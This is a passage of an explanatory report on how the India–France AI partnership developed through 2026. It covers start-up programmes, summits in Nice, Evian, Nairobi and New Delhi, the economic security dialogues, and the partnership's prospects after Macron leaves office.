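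The clearest benefit so far is places for Indian companies at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. The first ten companies took part in 2025, and a second group of ten presented their products there on 24 June 2026, ten days after the Nice meeting. The second group's fields included health, climate, space and industrial AI.

The leaders had just announced places for "an additional 10" start-ups. These could be the ten that presented in June or a further group, since India's IT ministry had discussed two more groups with the organisers. The total is either 20 or 30 companies. That is a tiny share of India's start-ups, but a few months in Paris can help a small company find its first European customers. There seem to be no published figures on how many of the first ten did so.

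The India–France Innovation Network, which Modi and Macron launched in February, is meant to reach many more companies. Four months later, their governments were still considering whether to set up a joint steering committee to run it. Who runs it matters, because a network of this kind is only useful if someone keeps it up to date and introduces people to each other.

Bharat Innovates brought 120 Indian start-ups and nearly 500 investors and business leaders to Nice for three days. The organisers arranged more than 1,350 business meetings, and India's Ministry of External Affairs reports funding commitments of over €220 million. That would average about €1.8 million per start-up, though a few companies probably received most of it. The start-ups came from 13 sectors, so only part of the money can have gone to AI. Investors often withdraw from a commitment after examining a company's accounts.

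#### VivaTech and Bengaluru

Modi then spoke in Paris on 18 June at VivaTech, Europe's largest technology fair. India was the fair's "AI Country Partner", and more than 80 Indian companies exhibited. In PMIndia's *PM's address during VivaTech 2026 in Paris* (2026), he calls France a "bridge" between the Indian and European technology sectors.

VivaTech's organisers also want a presence in India. On 19 February, the day of Macron's speech in New Delhi, they signed a letter of intent with the government of Karnataka, the state whose capital is Bengaluru. ETV Bharat's *Karnataka Signs LoI With VivaTech To Create Europe-India Startup, Innovation Corridor* (2026) describes a plan for a start-up "corridor" based on the Bengaluru Tech Summit, an annual fair. The plan would link two existing events rather than create an Indian edition of VivaTech.

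The first test was the Bengaluru fair of 17–19 November 2026, whose theme was "AI & Beyond", according to BioSpectrum India's *Karnataka to host 29th edition of Bengaluru Tech Summit 2026* (2026). VivaTech's part in it is unclear. The arrangement has the political advantage that this link with France does not depend on who is prime minister in New Delhi, because the Congress party, Modi's main national rival, governs Karnataka.

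### Did France and India act together at the larger summits?

Macron had told the New Delhi audience that he would promote inclusive AI at three further summits, or that he expected India to do so. France and India supported similar ideas at these summits but do not seem to have presented a joint plan at any of them.

#### Nairobi, May 2026

France and Kenya hosted the Africa Forward summit on 11–12 May. Macron and Kenyan President William Ruto had invited Modi, who thanked them in February and offered India's support in areas including AI, health and agriculture. Before the summit, Holzbauer (2026) wrote that France and India intended to give African start-ups easier access to compute. French officials hoped to combine French technology with Indian engineering in products for African markets.

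If Nice was Modi and Macron's first meeting since February, they cannot have met in Nairobi, and France and India do not appear to have launched a joint AI project there. The Roadmap, which the two countries adopted a month later, mentions Africa only indirectly. The two governments hope that their systems for sharing data can also help partners in the "Global South", a common term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

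#### Evian, June 2026

India had more influence at the G7 summit in Evian than an ordinary guest. Its officials took part in the preparatory meetings from January, and Modi spoke in the AI session on 17 June. Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar joined the technology executives who met the leaders, according to IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026).

Modi made four suggestions, which PMIndia published:

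- Developers should make AI systems safe from the start, instead of adding safeguards later.
- Countries should develop common standards and tests, as well as "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.
- Governments should cooperate against deepfakes, misinformation and online fraud.
- The benefits of AI should reach the Global South.

He gave aviation and shipping as examples of industries with successful global rules. AI governance is still far behind them. Aviation's common rules rest on a 1944 treaty and a United Nations agency that sets standards, and countries generally accept each other's safety certificates. France and India have promised only to encourage their regulators to cooperate.

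Modi's and Macron's positions were closest on access to the most advanced AI models. Five days earlier, the American government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models. Modi argued that democratic countries need such models to protect their power grids, banks and other critical systems from cyberattacks, and Macron was asking for much the same thing.

Their shared position was a change for Modi. In New Delhi he had said that AI benefits the world only when people share it. In Evian he still called for "broad and inclusive" access, but specifically for democracies. That limit may be sensible for models that can find security flaws, but it excludes many countries of the Global South.

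The G7 leaders issued a statement on protecting children online but did not adopt a separate declaration on AI. They said they would work with the leading companies to speed up the safe use of AI and change how chatbots talk to children. This outcome was closer to Macron's priorities than to Modi's request. India did not join Egypt, Kenya and South Korea in supporting the G7 statement on global economic imbalances, one of the main subjects on which Macron had sought India's help.

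#### New Delhi, September 2026

India hosted the BRICS summit on 12–13 September, where members adopted a 140-paragraph declaration supporting further cooperation on AI and digital public infrastructure. They also welcomed a network of start-up incubators and proposed a shared collection of digital public systems that other countries could copy. India therefore promoted the kind of AI that Macron had praised in February, based on wide access and public digital systems.

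France does not belong to BRICS, but China and Russia do. India could hardly repeat its Evian argument for reserving advanced AI for democracies there, because it would have divided the group. At the BRICS summit, India reused the Bharat Innovates name for an exhibition of 37 start-ups, three months after launching it with France. For the Indian government, France is one of several partners for the same policy.

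### What happened from July to December 2026?

The most regular contact after Nice was on economic security, which means protecting a country from shortages and from pressure by foreign suppliers. Four meetings stand out:

- **3 July, Aix-en-Provence:** The finance ministers discussed critical minerals, economic sovereignty and ways to increase investment, according to Prokerala's *India, France to boost cooperation in critical minerals, economic sovereignty* (2026).
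- **6–7 July, New Delhi:** The minerals working group met for the first time. The two countries' geological surveys identified possible joint work.
- **September, New York:** Ministers from India, France and the United Arab Emirates reviewed their cooperation on AI, space, energy and health, and agreed to meet regularly, as Mid-Day's *India-France-UAE discuss AI, space, health sciences and energy at UNGA* (2026) reports.
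- **10 November, Paris:** Senior diplomats held the first Economic Security and Critical Technologies Dialogue. They also held a third round of talks on space.

The November dialogue was the most important of these for technology. Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, and Martin Briens, the top official at the French foreign ministry, led the talks, which covered supply chains, critical technologies, cybersecurity and industrial partnerships. India's foreign ministry said the dialogue complemented the Innovation Roadmap, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India and France Strengthen Cooperation in Critical Technologies, cyber security* (2026). The two sides agreed to work on the "priorities identified" but do not seem to have published them.

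Neither The Indian Awaaz nor IANS mentions AI or the AI Working Group in its account of the November talks. AI may still have come up as a critical technology. The work on minerals could help AI indirectly, because manufacturers need materials such as gallium and germanium for some chips and for the optical links in data centres. But more secure supplies of raw materials would not enable France or India to make advanced AI chips.

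There was no comparable progress on funding or company deals. The governments do not appear to have announced a joint AI fund in the second half of 2026, and no large AI contract between a French and an Indian company seems to have followed the Roadmap. Mistral's main announcement for the region in November was its headquarters in Singapore.

#### The 2027 summit in Geneva

Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Macron said in Nice that he was delighted France and India would "keep on working" on it, but the two countries have not published a joint proposal. The AI Working Group could prepare one, for instance on testing models in several languages.

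France and India will have fewer opportunities to set the agenda elsewhere after 2026. At the end of the year, France hands the G7 presidency to the United States, and India hands the BRICS presidency to China. Both countries had hoped to use these groups, but the United States and China are the two powers Macron and Modi do not want to depend on.

### Will the partnership outlast Macron?

Macron's second term ends in May 2027, and the French constitution does not allow a third in a row. Commentators have written much about his friendship with Modi but apparently little about what will happen to the AI partnership when he leaves. Chand calls the results of the Nice meeting "substantive and transformational", but he wrote two days after it, too early to know whether anyone would carry them out. Ifri considered the wider relationship between India and Europe fragile.

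The broader Franco-Indian relationship will very probably survive. Since 1998 it has lasted through four French presidents and four Indian prime ministers, and arms contracts tie the two countries together for decades. A new French president of any party would have strong reasons to keep India as a customer and partner.

The work on AI is more vulnerable because so much of it has depended on the two leaders. They met five times between February 2025 and June 2026, and their governments saved most announcements for visits. Macron's successor may care less about AI or be less close to Modi, whose term runs until 2029.

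Projects with their own staff and money are the most likely to continue. The research centre CEFIPRA has funded Franco-Indian science for 40 years, and hospitals and universities can keep working together without a presidential visit. The new dialogue on economic security also has a good chance of continuing, because senior civil servants run it and both countries need safer supply chains. The AI Working Group has no known chair or programme. If it has not met by May 2027, the next French president could abandon it without cancelling any existing work.
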